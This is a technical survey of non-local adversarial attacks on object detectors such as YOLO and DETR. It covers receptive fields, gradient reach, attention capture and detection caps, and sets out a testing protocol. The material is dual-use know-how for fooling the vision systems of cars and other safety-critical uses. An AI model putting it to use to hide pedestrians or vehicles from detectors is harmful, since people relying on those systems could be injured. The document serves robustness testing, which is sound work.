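# Non-local adversarial attacks on object detectors

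## What a non-local attack is and what a test must show

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with the name of the object inside it and a confidence score. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image (the perturbation) that makes the output wrong. The attack is non-local if the boxes that go wrong lie away from the changed pixels. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) added slight noise to the left part of a street scene from KITTI, a dataset of images recorded from a car, and kept the right part unchanged. YOLOv5, a popular detector, then missed bicycles on the right.

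### Boxes, confidence and mAP

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, represent a box as six values: its left, top, right and bottom edges, a class label, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The class comes from a fixed list, such as the 80 classes in COCO, a common benchmark of everyday photographs. The detector returns only boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold that the user sets, so the threshold can determine whether a perturbation makes an object disappear from the output. For example, if a cyclist's box has a confidence of 0.52, a perturbation that lowers it by 0.03 removes the box at a threshold of 0.5 but leaves the output almost unchanged at a threshold of 0.25.

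Detectors tend to propose several overlapping boxes for one object, so most finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. This makes boxes depend on one another, because if one disappears, a neighbour that was deleted for overlapping it can come back. Detection transformers, a newer family of detectors, do not use this step (*Corrupting Attention*, 2026).

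The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(a,b) = \frac{|a \cap b|}{|a \cup b|}$$

IoU falls quickly as a box shifts. If a 100-by-100-pixel box moves sideways by 20 pixels, its old and new positions share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.67. A shift of a third of the box's width lowers the IoU to 0.5. Evaluators commonly count a box as correct only if its class matches that of a real object and its IoU with the object's annotated box exceeds 0.5. A real object without a box is a missed detection, and a box where there is no object is a ghost detection. A box that shifts too far therefore counts as two errors, one false box and one object not found.

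Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between them as one number per class, and mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists average precision at an IoU of 0.5 as the metric of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. COCO's main figure, which NeuroBench's *COCO mAP* describes, averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it is lower for the same detector. The confidence threshold also affects the score. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, measured YOLOv3 on COCO without any attack and got an mAP of 55.4 at a confidence threshold of 0.001, 50.3 at 0.1 and 40.9 at 0.5. Some published attacks lower mAP by little more than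 this 14.5-point difference.

### Faint noise, patches and access

An attacker can keep a perturbation faint by capping its norm, a measure of its size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and two perturbations with nearly the same $L_2$ norm can differ greatly in visibility. In a 416-by-416 colour image with values from 0 to 255, adding 1 to every value gives an $L_2$ norm of about 720, and nobody would see the difference. Changing eight values from 0 to 255, fewer than three pixels' worth, gives about 721 and leaves visible specks. *Corrupting Attention* uses an $L_\infty$ cap, which rules out specks of that kind. Neither norm restricts where in the image the changes can be.

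A patch is the opposite case. It replaces the pixels in a small region outright, and a person can see it easily. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, write the altered image as

$$x' = x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m$$

where $x$ is the original image, $z$ the patch, and $m$ a grid that is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere; $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The only limit on $z$ is that its colours must be ones an image can hold.

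Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. The attacker can therefore compute which small change to each pixel would hurt the detector most. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and at best can submit images and read the outputs, with or without confidence scores. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Real attackers seldom have full knowledge, but white-box tests are still useful because, as NIST points out, they show the worst case.

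### Two sets of pixels

The definition of a non-local attack rests on two sets of pixels. The perturbation mask $M$ holds the pixels that the tester allows to change. The target set $T$ holds the pixels inside the boxes whose change the tester wants to show. The attack is non-local if everything outside $M$ stays identical and the two sets share no pixel:

$$x'_p = x_p \ \text{ for every } p \notin M, \qquad M \cap T = \varnothing$$

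The contents of $T$ depend on the error. For a missed detection, $T$ is the box in the clean prediction, which is the detector's output on the unaltered image. For a ghost detection, it is the new box. For a box that moved, $T$ should include both the old and new positions, because a box that moves onto the mask contains altered pixels. The definition doesn't depend on the attack's strength or visibility, so both faint noise and a conspicuous patch can qualify.

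The condition refers to boxes, and a box is larger than the object in it. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes an image in which YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When the researchers also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Background inside the box and background outside it can both mislead a detector, but only the second effect is non-local, so a test that changes pixels inside the box does not demonstrate a non-local attack, even if it leaves the object itself untouched.

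Overlap between an added object and the original boxes can account for much of an apparent non-local effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues also pasted an object from one photograph into another, moved it across the picture in small steps, and compared the boxes at each position with the clean prediction. Over 29 images, the average overlap with the clean boxes fell below 0.5 at 20.6 percent of positions. When they excluded positions where the pasted object covered part of an original box, the figure was 4.5 percent. The remaining effect is still striking, given that nobody had optimised anything.

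An attack that puts a sticker on the target object does not meet the definition of a non-local attack. NIST describes one in which black and white stickers on a road sign stop a model from recognising it. The mask lies inside the target's bounding box, and the detector makes an error about an object whose appearance has changed.

The other is the patch that only creates boxes on itself. In a recent example, *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), posters that look like road surface make 3D detectors for cars report ghost obstacles where the posters are. The success rate on one model was 62.6 percent at the loosest distance setting, against 1.5 percent with no poster. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018), Li, Bian and colleagues placed faint patches in the background, outside the objects' boxes. But the part of their method that creates ghosts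 works on candidate boxes that overlap the patches, so only the hiding of real objects is non-local.

It can be hard to tell a non-local effect from false detections on the patch. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a 20-by-20 patch to make a detector report the patch as a television and ignore everything else. With the patch in the top left corner of each image, the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from 75.1 to 0.98. If the other objects vanished, the effect was non-local. But when Lee and Kolter tried the same training method on YOLOv3, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still detected the other objects. They attribute this to the training target, which is mostly met once the detector recognises the patch. A low mAP does not show that the other objects vanished, because many false boxes on the patch can lower the score even when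 every real object is still detected. Saha and colleagues therefore removed all false boxes at the patch before computing mAP, which seems the right rule for any test of a non-local effect.

### Why it matters

Protecting the objects a detector looks for, such as by keeping road signs free of stickers, does not stop a perturbation elsewhere in the scene. Doan and colleagues suggest that stickers on static objects beside the road might affect the detection of a moving vehicle ahead, and Lee and Kolter imagine a well-made sign on the sidewalk that hides both pedestrians and cars. Both scenarios are still hypothetical. Doan and colleagues altered only digital images. Lee and Kolter printed a patch and showed it to a webcam, but it had less effect on objects farther away.

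A patch's distance from an object does little to guarantee that the detector will still find the object. Xiang and colleagues report that DetectorGuard, until then the only provable defence against object-hiding patches, could certify about 30 percent of the objects in PASCAL VOC and about 10 percent in COCO against a single patch that covered 1 percent of the pixels and was far from the object. Their own method certified two to six times as many, still well short of all. Objects that could not be proven safe may still be safe in practice.

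Adding random noise to training images is a common way to make a model more robust. Doan and colleagues conclude from their bicycle example that this is insufficient, even if the noise covers the whole image. They report no experiment with a noise-trained detector, so their conclusion is an inference, but other measurements support it. When Li and colleagues put random noise into their background patches at the same strength as their attack, the mAP of one Faster R-CNN model fell from 66.0 to 65.8. Noise optimised to lower the scores of real objects reduced it to 39.9. A detector that random noise barely affects has little to gain from training on it, because the damage comes from particular patterns that random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

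These attack results concern older detectors, but newer ones also depend on an object's surroundings, which is what a non-local attack exploits. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO images, placed them on other natural backgrounds, and tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector. For YOLO26 it rose by 159 percent while average precision stayed at about 93 percent of its clean value, which is another reason to count missed objects directly. The study involved no attack and changed the whole background at once, so its figures do not carry over to a small mask far from the object.

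### Where the idea comes from

Most of the elements of non-local attacks appeared in 2018, slightly before the 2019 work on context that people often cite. DPatch came out in June. In August, Rosenfeld and colleagues used the word "non-local" to describe how pasting an elephant into an image of a room changed the detection of cups and books elsewhere in the image. In September, Li and colleagues introduced faint patches confined to the background. In 2019, Lee and Kolter used a physical patch that did not cover the objects, and Saha and colleagues used patches in the corner of an image to hide one chosen class. The name "butterfly effect" dates from 2022, when Doan and colleagues made distance from the objects an explicit goal of a search that needs no access to the detector's internals.

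### What each step of a test must deliver

1. The tester predicts how far influence can travel inside the detector. The result should be a distance in pixels or a map, and it should exist before any search begins, because a prediction made afterwards will fit whatever the search found.

2. Next comes the perturbation mask, along with the list of boxes under attack and the gap, which is the shortest pixel distance from the mask to the edge of an affected box. The clean prediction belongs in the record too. Lee and Kolter's main result shows what happens without a fixed mask. Their patch cut mAP from 55.4 to 13.8, but it landed at random places in each image and could cover objects, so the figure mixes hiding at a distance with plain obstruction.

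3. The search for a perturbation must deliver the altered image itself, in a lossless file, so that anyone can check that the pixels outside the mask are identical and that the colours are legal. Lee and Kolter point out that the original DPatch method never enforced legal colours. In their tests it left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 9.2 without that limit and 39.6 with it, although in the second test they also moved, rotated and resized the patch. The record should state the attacker's access and the effort spent, since a search that finds nothing may simply have been too short. It also needs a control with random noise of equal strength in the same mask.

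4. Recording the errors means pairing each clean box with its counterpart in the new output, with both confidences and the IoU between them, at a stated threshold. Ghost detections that touch the mask go in a separate column.

5. A fix needs a fresh attack by someone who knows how the fix works. NIST recounts that researchers broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one, which is a poor record for defences that had passed their authors' own tests. The tester should report the repaired detector's mAP on clean images next to the new attack's result, because a detector that ignores its surroundings may also find fewer objects on an ordinary day.

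## How far influence travels through convolution, pooling and post-processing

A perturbation can alter a distant box only if the detector's computation connects the changed pixels to the numbers that define the box. Convolution, the main operation in most detectors, makes such connections only over a limited distance. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input and computes each output value, or unit, from the input values under the kernel. With a 3-by-3 kernel, a unit depends on a 3-by-3 square of the layer below, each value in that square depends on a 3-by-3 square one layer further down, and so on to the pixels. The square of pixels that a unit depends on is its receptive field. If a network has only convolutional layers, changes outside this field cannot affect the unit.

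### Receptive-field arithmetic

The stride of a layer is the number of positions the kernel moves between one output and the next. A stride of 2 halves the resolution, so neighbouring units then stand for points twice as far apart in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the field for $L$ layers with kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

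$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, times the accumulated stride of the layers before it. Five 3-by-3 layers of stride 2 give fields of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 pixels. The accumulated stride is then 32, so each further 3-by-3 layer of stride 1 adds 64 pixels, more than the first five layers together. Nine such layers bring the field to 639 pixels, about the width of the 640-pixel images that many detectors take as input.

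Dilation spreads a kernel's weights apart, so the formula treats a dilated kernel as a larger one. A 3-by-3 kernel with a dilation factor of 4 counts as 9-by-9. When branches of a network merge, the branch with the largest receptive field sets the receptive field of the result. This matters for detectors because most of them merge coarse feature maps into fine ones. A unit in the fine map, which is used to find small objects, therefore also gets the receptive field of the coarse map.

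The formula gives the full width of the receptive field around a unit, but the tester needs a distance from the edge of a box. A field of 427 pixels extends 213 pixels to each side of the unit. If the unit is in the middle of an object 100 pixels wide, pixels up to 163 pixels beyond the edge of the box can influence it. But a unit near the object's edge can also produce the box, so 213 is the safer distance for ruling out an effect.

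Published widths for well-known networks are only a rough guide. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many detectors use to extract features, Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, list 427 for the version in torchvision, a common software library. Both are right because the two versions place their strides differently. The first two layers cover 11 pixels, and sixteen 3-by-3 convolutions add the rest, by amounts that depend on the strides. The tester should therefore calculate the width from the layers of the model at hand. For some networks the width will be too large to rule anything out, since the table by Araujo and colleagues runs up to 3,039 pixels.

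A wide receptive field also doesn't mean that everything inside it matters. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), whose *PatchGuard* defence relies on small receptive fields, give ResNet-50's 483-pixel field as one reason patches fool it. A patch covering 3 percent of the pixels made the classifier wrong on 99.9 percent of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch lay inside the field of most units in the last layer, but the share of all last-layer units that would make a wrong prediction on their own rose only from 59.9 to 84.4 percent. Most of the damage to the final prediction came from a few units with very large values.

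### The effective receptive field

Some units barely respond to a patch within their receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explained this by counting the paths from each pixel to the unit. A pixel at the centre of the field has a great many paths to the unit, while a pixel in the corner has only one.

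Their measure of influence is the gradient, the rate at which the unit's value changes when one pixel changes slightly. Take $n$ layers with $k$-by-$k$ kernels, stride 1, equal weights and no other operations. Back-propagation computes the gradient by starting with a 1 at the unit and working back towards the pixels, and at each layer it spreads every value evenly over the $k$ positions of the kernel along each axis. The result at a pixel equals the probability that $n$ random steps, each drawn from those $k$ positions, end there. The sum of many independent steps follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, approximately. One step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, so the standard deviation after $n$ layers is

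$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 50 layers of 3-by-3 kernels, the receptive field is 101 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is 5.8 pixels. About 95 percent of the influence along each axis comes from within 11 pixels of the centre, although the field extends 50 pixels in each direction. The outermost pixel on the axis accounts for 1 part in $3^{50}$, or about $10^{-24}$. With 200 layers the field grows to 401 pixels but $\sigma$ only to 11.5, because the field grows in proportion to depth and $\sigma$ in proportion to the square root of depth. Luo and colleagues call the central region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

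The derivation assumes that every layer has the same non-negative weights. For random weights that average zero, the same argument applies to the variance of the gradient. The gradient's typical size is the square root of the variance, which makes the bell 1.4 times as wide, or 8.2 pixels in the example. Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, make the gradient depend on the image, so the argument needs further assumptions about independence. The Gaussian also describes the distribution as a whole, and the true value at any single pixel can be far from the curve. The curve is least reliable far out in the tail, which is where non-local attacks work.

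Real networks differ from the plain stack in ways that mostly widen the effective field. It grew considerably when Luo and colleagues replaced 3 of 15 ordinary layers with layers of stride 2, and also when they used dilated layers. Training widens it too. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to about 150 during training. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, make the effective field smaller.

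Kim and colleagues fitted Gaussians to nine trained ResNets and their variants, and got standard deviations of 57 to 97 pixels. The square-root rule did not hold: ResNet-152 has a theoretical receptive field of 1,451 pixels, more than three times that of ResNet-50, but its standard deviation was about 60 pixels, compared with about 63 for ResNet-50. They used 224-pixel images, so they could not measure influence from much farther than 112 pixels. In trained networks, stride seems to be a better guide to how the standard deviation grows. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that, for ResNet-50 on COCO images, the standard deviation grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next, close to the stride of 2 between stages.

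Measurements on detectors confirm that influence is concentrated near the centre. In a gas leak detector with a ResNet-18 feature extractor, half of the gradient fell within 3.6 percent of the image area and 99 percent within 25.5 percent, according to *Edge-Aware and Content-Adaptive Infrared Gas Leak Detection for Industrial Safety Monitoring* (2025). If these areas were square, their sides would be 19 and 50 percent of the image's width.

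*ScopeMamba-YOLO* (Fan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) measured YOLOv8s, a small YOLO model, on 640-pixel aerial photographs. Back-propagating from the central position of the fine feature map put 14.7 percent of the gradient outside the central 320-by-320 square, at least 160 pixels away. Removing the coarsest stage of the network and adding a finer one, as designers often do for small objects, reduced that share to 0.8 percent. The long reach of the fine map therefore came largely from the coarse stage. Because the share can differ by a factor of 18 between two detectors from the same family, a figure for "YOLO" is of little use without the exact architecture.

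### Why a weak average influence is still enough

A tiny gradient at each distant pixel sounds harmless, and for random changes it is. An attacker can choose the direction of every change, though, so that all the tiny effects add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, work out the size of the sum. Suppose that no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, which is an $L_\infty$ budget. The most damaging choice raises each value by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where it is negative, or the reverse. If the attacker may change only the mask $M$, the score $s$ can move by about

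$$\Delta s \approx \epsilon \sum_{i \in M} \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

where $i$ runs over the colour values in the mask. For example, let the mask contain 200,000 colour values, about 67,000 pixels. With an average absolute gradient of 0.0001 and a budget of 8/255, which is hard to see, the score can move by about 0.63. That would take a confidence of 0.8 down to 0.17. If the same values moved by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.0014, roughly 450 times smaller.

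The formula can also predict an attack's first-order effect from a map of gradients. In YOLOv8s, changing only the pixels outside the central square has about 14.7 percent of the first-order effect of changing the whole image at the same budget, at least on the feature that Fan and colleagues measured. That may be enough, because an attack on the whole image is usually far stronger than it needs to be.

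The real change can be larger or smaller than this estimate, which assumes the network is linear near the clean image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order effect dominated in their experiments, which concerned image classifiers and faint changes. Pixels that are already black or white can move in only one direction, which lowers the real effect in dark or overexposed areas. An attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each can have a larger effect than the formula predicts. The approximation is even less accurate for a visible patch, because the gradient at the clean image gives little information about what happens once the patch has completely replaced the pixels. A low estimate is a reason to search elsewhere first, but it doesn't prove safety.

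Image size also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in common untrained networks the summed absolute gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. In their experiments this dependence persisted after training, though stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the network's response smooth) weakened it. The tester should therefore use the resolution at which the detector will run.

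*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) provides evidence that does not depend on gradients. For each detection, the researchers searched for a minimal set of pixels that still produces it when the rest of the image is masked. In 62 percent of cases the set extended beyond the bounding box. They then applied a single step of blur, noise, a small shift or a change in brightness to only the pixels of the set outside the box. With YOLOv11 this removed the detection in 3.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.8 percent when they changed the pixels inside the box. With RT-DETR, a detection transformer, the rates were 0.07 and 0.10 percent.

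These rates are small, but the changes were not optimised, and a successful change outside the box in YOLOv11 covered only about 950 pixels on average. A sufficient set of pixels can produce a detection on an otherwise blank image, but the detection may not depend on those pixels when the rest of the image is present. This probably explains why most detections survived.

### Paths that ignore distance

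The receptive-field formula does not account for operations that give every unit access to the entire image in one step. Attention layers do this with weights they compute from the image, and three older mechanisms do it without attention.

**Global pooling.** Global average pooling replaces a feature map with its mean over all positions. Designers often use the mean to scale or mix features everywhere in the map. In the detector by Fan and colleagues, it sets the balance between a short and a long kernel at every position, so a change in one corner of the image alters the computation everywhere. A few extreme values can dominate the mean. On a 40-by-40 map where every value is 1, raising 16 of the 1,600 values to 101 doubles the mean. The patches in PatchGuard exploited this by creating very large values in a few places, but they attacked a classifier, where the mean feeds almost directly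 into the output. In a detector, the mean usually passes through a gate that limits its effect to a factor between 0 and 1, so the damage is probably smaller.

**Normalisation.** Normalisation layers subtract a mean from their input and divide by a standard deviation. Whether this lets a change in one part of an image affect distant boxes depends on where those two statistics come from. Batch normalisation, which is common in detectors, uses statistics saved during training once the model is in use, so it does not extend how far influence travels. Instance normalisation computes them from all positions in the current image. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025) ran networks that outline cells and tissue on overlapping blocks of large microscope volumes, and compared the two predictions for the same central region. With saved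 statistics, the predictions agreed exactly. With instance normalisation, they differed by a median of 5 to 20 percent on a common overlap measure, although the pixels within the range of the convolutions were identical.

The two kinds of network had the same effective receptive field when measured by gradients, so a tester who looked only at the size of the bright spot in a gradient map would have missed the effect. The ordinary contents of a neighbouring block were enough to cause it, without an attacker. Rescaling each block by its own brightness range before passing it to the network also caused mismatches, so the tester should check the image preparation as well.

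Detectors limit how many boxes they return and keep those with the highest confidence. If false boxes elsewhere in the image fill the list, a real object can disappear even though its own score has not changed. Ultralytics reports that its YOLO26 detector produces 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640-pixel image, and by default it returns at most 300. A real object drops out only if 300 other boxes score higher, so objects detected with low confidence drop out first.

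A mask of 160 by 160 pixels covers 6 percent of such an image and contains 525 candidate positions, which is enough in principle to fill the list. If the detector uses non-maximum suppression, the false boxes must also not overlap each other too much. YOLO26 has an optional output head that skips suppression, which would remove this requirement.

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made YOLOv5s produce more than 20,000 false candidates, out of a possible 25,200, on over 90 percent of test images. The method gives more weight to parts of the image that hold few boxes, so an attacker could influence where the false boxes appear. However, the attack changed the whole image and was meant to slow the detector down. Nobody has shown that it can crowd out a real object using a small, distant mask. The slowdown also doesn't depend on distance. On a small onboard computer, the average processing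 time rose 13-fold, which delayed every box, including the correct ones.

The position of a cap affects what a tester sees. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes caps on the work that enters an expensive stage from caps on the results that leave it. Faster R-CNN has both. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and its second stage classifies them. *DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, presents an interactive tool for inspecting this detector and describes limits of 1,000 regions after the first stage and 100 boxes at the end. The detector never classifies a region that the first limit removes, but raising the second limit restores a correct box that it had removed. A limit can also change without the tester's knowledge. According to Ultralytics' *New Release* for version 8.4.135, the software now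 raises the default limit when the dataset has images with more objects. A test record should therefore state the limit actually used.

Non-maximum suppression has a shorter reach. A false box can delete a real one only if the two overlap heavily. At a threshold of 0.7, a false box that contains the real one and has the same height can extend past it by at most 43 percent of the real box's width. One deletion can also trigger another in a chain, but each step spans only about the width of a box.

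### Measuring reach on one's own detector

The same back-propagation that Luo and colleagues used works on a finished detector, with a box score in place of an inner unit.

1. Put the model in evaluation mode and run it on the clean image. In training mode, batch normalisation uses statistics of the current images, which would add a global path that is absent in real use.

2. Pick one box and find the candidate behind it in the raw output, before suppression and the cap. Use its class score before the final function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Near 1 that function is almost flat: at a confidence of 0.99, its slope is about 0.01, so the gradient would look a hundred times too small.

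3. Set the gradient to 1 at this score and to 0 at all other outputs, and back-propagate to the pixels. Take absolute values and add up the three colour channels. The result is a map of influence for this box on this image.

4. Add up the map over all pixels at least 50 pixels from the edge of the box, then 100, 150 and so on, and multiply each sum by the budget. Compare the results with the change that the score needs. To lower a confidence from 0.8 to a threshold of 0.25, the raw score must fall by about 2.5. The largest gap at which the estimate still exceeds this number is the predicted reach.

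5. Repeat the measurement for many boxes and images, because a single map is sparse and depends on the image. Fan and colleagues averaged 200 images.

Step 3 takes the absolute value because an attacker can use gradients of either sign. Kim and colleagues instead discarded negative gradients before averaging, which is suitable for showing what supports a feature. For a box that might move, the starting point is the coordinate of one of its edges. For a ghost detection, it is a candidate in an empty area with a score below the threshold.

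The average map describes the detector in general, but the map for a particular image better predicts an attack on that image. Either map can show a checkerboard pattern, which Kim and colleagues trace to odd-sized kernels with stride 2 that use some pixels more often than their neighbours. Moving a small mask by one pixel can therefore change the estimate, so it is worth trying several positions.

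A separate check can detect paths that carry almost no gradient. It replaces every pixel outside the chosen candidate's theoretical receptive field with noise and compares the raw scores before and after. If they differ by more than rounding error, the detector has a path that the receptive field calculation missed, such as instance normalisation or global pooling. Buglakova and colleagues use the same idea when they compare overlapping blocks.

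### Tracing a change module by module

When a perturbation changes a distant box, the tester can find which path carried the influence by running the detector on the clean and altered images and comparing the saved outputs of each module. The comparison is made at the affected object's positions, since the features under the mask will differ in any case.

Vellaichamy and colleagues built their tool for this kind of comparison. It shows a clean and an attacked image side by side, with Faster R-CNN's feature maps, scores for possible objects, and corrections to the proposed boxes at five scales. In one example, the attack shifted the box around a train. The finest feature map hardly differed between the two runs, and clear differences appeared only at the coarsest scale, in the box corrections. In another example, false objects appeared in an empty sky, and the finest map already contained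 scattered activity. Their attack was not confined to a distant mask, but the same comparison works for one that is.

If the clean and attacked runs first differ at the object in a coarse feature map, the influence probably travelled through convolutions with a wide receptive field. A change at all positions right after a pooling or normalisation layer suggests a global path. If the object's candidate box has the same raw score in both runs but is missing from the output, the cause is non-maximum suppression or the cap on the number of detections. The tester can check the cap by raising it.

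A difference in a module's output doesn't prove that the module caused the error, because small differences appear almost everywhere in a deep network. A tester can check this by running the altered image again with the saved clean output restored at the suspect point. For a global pooling layer, this means restoring only the clean mean and leaving all other features altered. If the missing box returns, the change in the mean helped remove it.

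## How attention layers connect distant regions

In a standard attention layer, every location in an image can draw on every other, without the receptive field limit of convolution. A change in one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner in a single step. The layer computes new attention weights for each image, which determine how much each location draws on the others, and a perturbation that changes these weights can affect the detection of an object anywhere in the image.

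### Queries, keys, values and softmax

DETR started the family of detection transformers in 2020. It begins with a convolutional network, called the backbone, which turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors, called tokens. With the usual ResNet-50 backbone, each token stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 800 by 1,280 pixels gives 1,000 tokens. An encoder with six attention layers updates the tokens, and a decoder turns them into boxes.

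In each attention layer, three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ to get a score. The softmax function converts the scores into weights, and the weights set how much of each value goes into the new version of token $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

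Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The weights for one query are positive and sum to 1. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each calculation is called a head. The layer then adds the heads' combined output to the original token, so part of its content is kept.

The attention formula contains no term for the distance between two tokens. DETR adds a position code to each token, so the network can learn to give nearby tokens more weight, but the architecture does not require this.

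The exponential in the softmax makes the weights very sensitive to a single high score. Suppose that a query has equal scores for 1,000 keys, so that each gets 0.1 percent of the weight. Raising one key's score by 3 gives it 2 percent. Raising it by 7 gives it 52 percent, and by 10 gives it 96 percent, which leaves 4 percent for the other 999 tokens together. In general, if a key has weight $a$ and its score rises by $\Delta$ while the others stay the same, its new weight is

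$$a' = \frac{a e^{\Delta}}{1 - a + a e^{\Delta}}$$

For a key with attention weight $a$ to take half the total weight, its score must rise by $\ln((1-a)/a)$. The required rise is 6.9 for a starting weight of 0.1 percent and 11.5 for 0.001 percent, so a key with a hundredth of the weight needs only 4.6 more. Larger images therefore offer little protection, because having four times as many tokens with equal scores increases the required rise by only 1.4.

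When a key in the corner of the image captures most of the attention weight, a token on a distant car receives mostly the corner's value instead of context from the rest of the car. The decoder adds a second path by which the corner can affect distant detections. Its object queries, learned vectors that can each become one box, attend to all the encoder's tokens through another attention layer.

In practice, distance still has some effect on attention. The attention maps in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) show scores that fall with distance from the query and are higher among neighbouring tokens of the same object. When the researchers trained a patch to draw attention from the entire image, the maps changed most near the patch. They argue that a single patch can hardly match both object and background tokens, because their features differ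 too much. The maps come from example images, and the paper does not test a non-local attack, since it places the patch on the object. Still, the results suggest that a non-local patch's effect will weaken with distance from the object, even though the attention formula sets no limit.

### Why ordinary gradients miss the attention weights

Attackers usually improve a patch by following the gradient of the detector's error. *Corrupting Attention* and earlier work found that this works poorly on attention weights. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues first explained why in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), where they named their attack Attention-Fool.

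A change in the patch can affect the output of an attention head in two ways: it can alter the values that the head adds up, or it can alter the weights. By the product rule, the gradient is a sum of two terms:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x} = \sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x} + \sum_j \frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial x}\, v_j$$

Lovisotto and colleagues found that the median ratio of the weight term to the value term was about 1 to 20 in most layers of the image transformers they tested. An attack that follows the gradient therefore treats the weights as nearly constant and works almost entirely through the values. The ratio varies between layers. Over 100 COCO images, it was about 1 to 5 in the first encoder layer of one DETR model and 1 to 29 in the second.

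Because of the softmax's shape, an attention weight $a$ changes with its own score at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is close to zero when $a$ is close to 0 or 1. In the example with 1,000 equal keys, this rate is about 0.001. A straight-line estimate therefore gives a key 0.8 percent of the weight after its score rises by 7, but the true figure is 52 percent.

A gradient map already predicts the effect of visible patches poorly, and for a detector with attention it probably underestimates the effect a patch in the corner can have.

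### When one key captures most queries

An attack can easily raise one key's score for a single query, but to make all of an image's objects disappear, it has to raise that score for nearly all queries at once. Lovisotto and colleagues studied when this is possible in an artificial setting. They drew random tokens whose entries had mean $\mu$ and variance 1, then multiplied them by $-w$ to get queries and by $w$ to get keys. The attacker could change one token by at most $\epsilon$ per entry. They counted the attack as successful if at least 95 percent of the queries gave that token's key an attention weight of 0.99 or more.

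The necessary $\epsilon$ fell under three conditions: larger learned weights $w$, more entries $d$ per query and key, and tokens whose mean $\mu$ lies farther from zero. The dot product explains all three. If the attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ from every entry of the token, the score of its key rises for each query by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx w^2 \epsilon \left(\mu\sqrt{d} + z\right)$$

where $z$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that differs from query to query. With $\mu = 1$ and $d = 64$, the rise is about $8w^2\epsilon$, and it varies between queries by only about $w^2\epsilon$, so practically every query shifts towards the attacker's key. With $\mu = 0$ the rise is positive for half of the queries and negative for the other half, and no single change can capture them all.

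Off-centre tokens produce one cluster of queries and a separate cluster of keys. A key that moves towards the query cluster gets closer to all queries at once, whereas if queries and keys are intermingled, moving closer to some queries means moving away from others.

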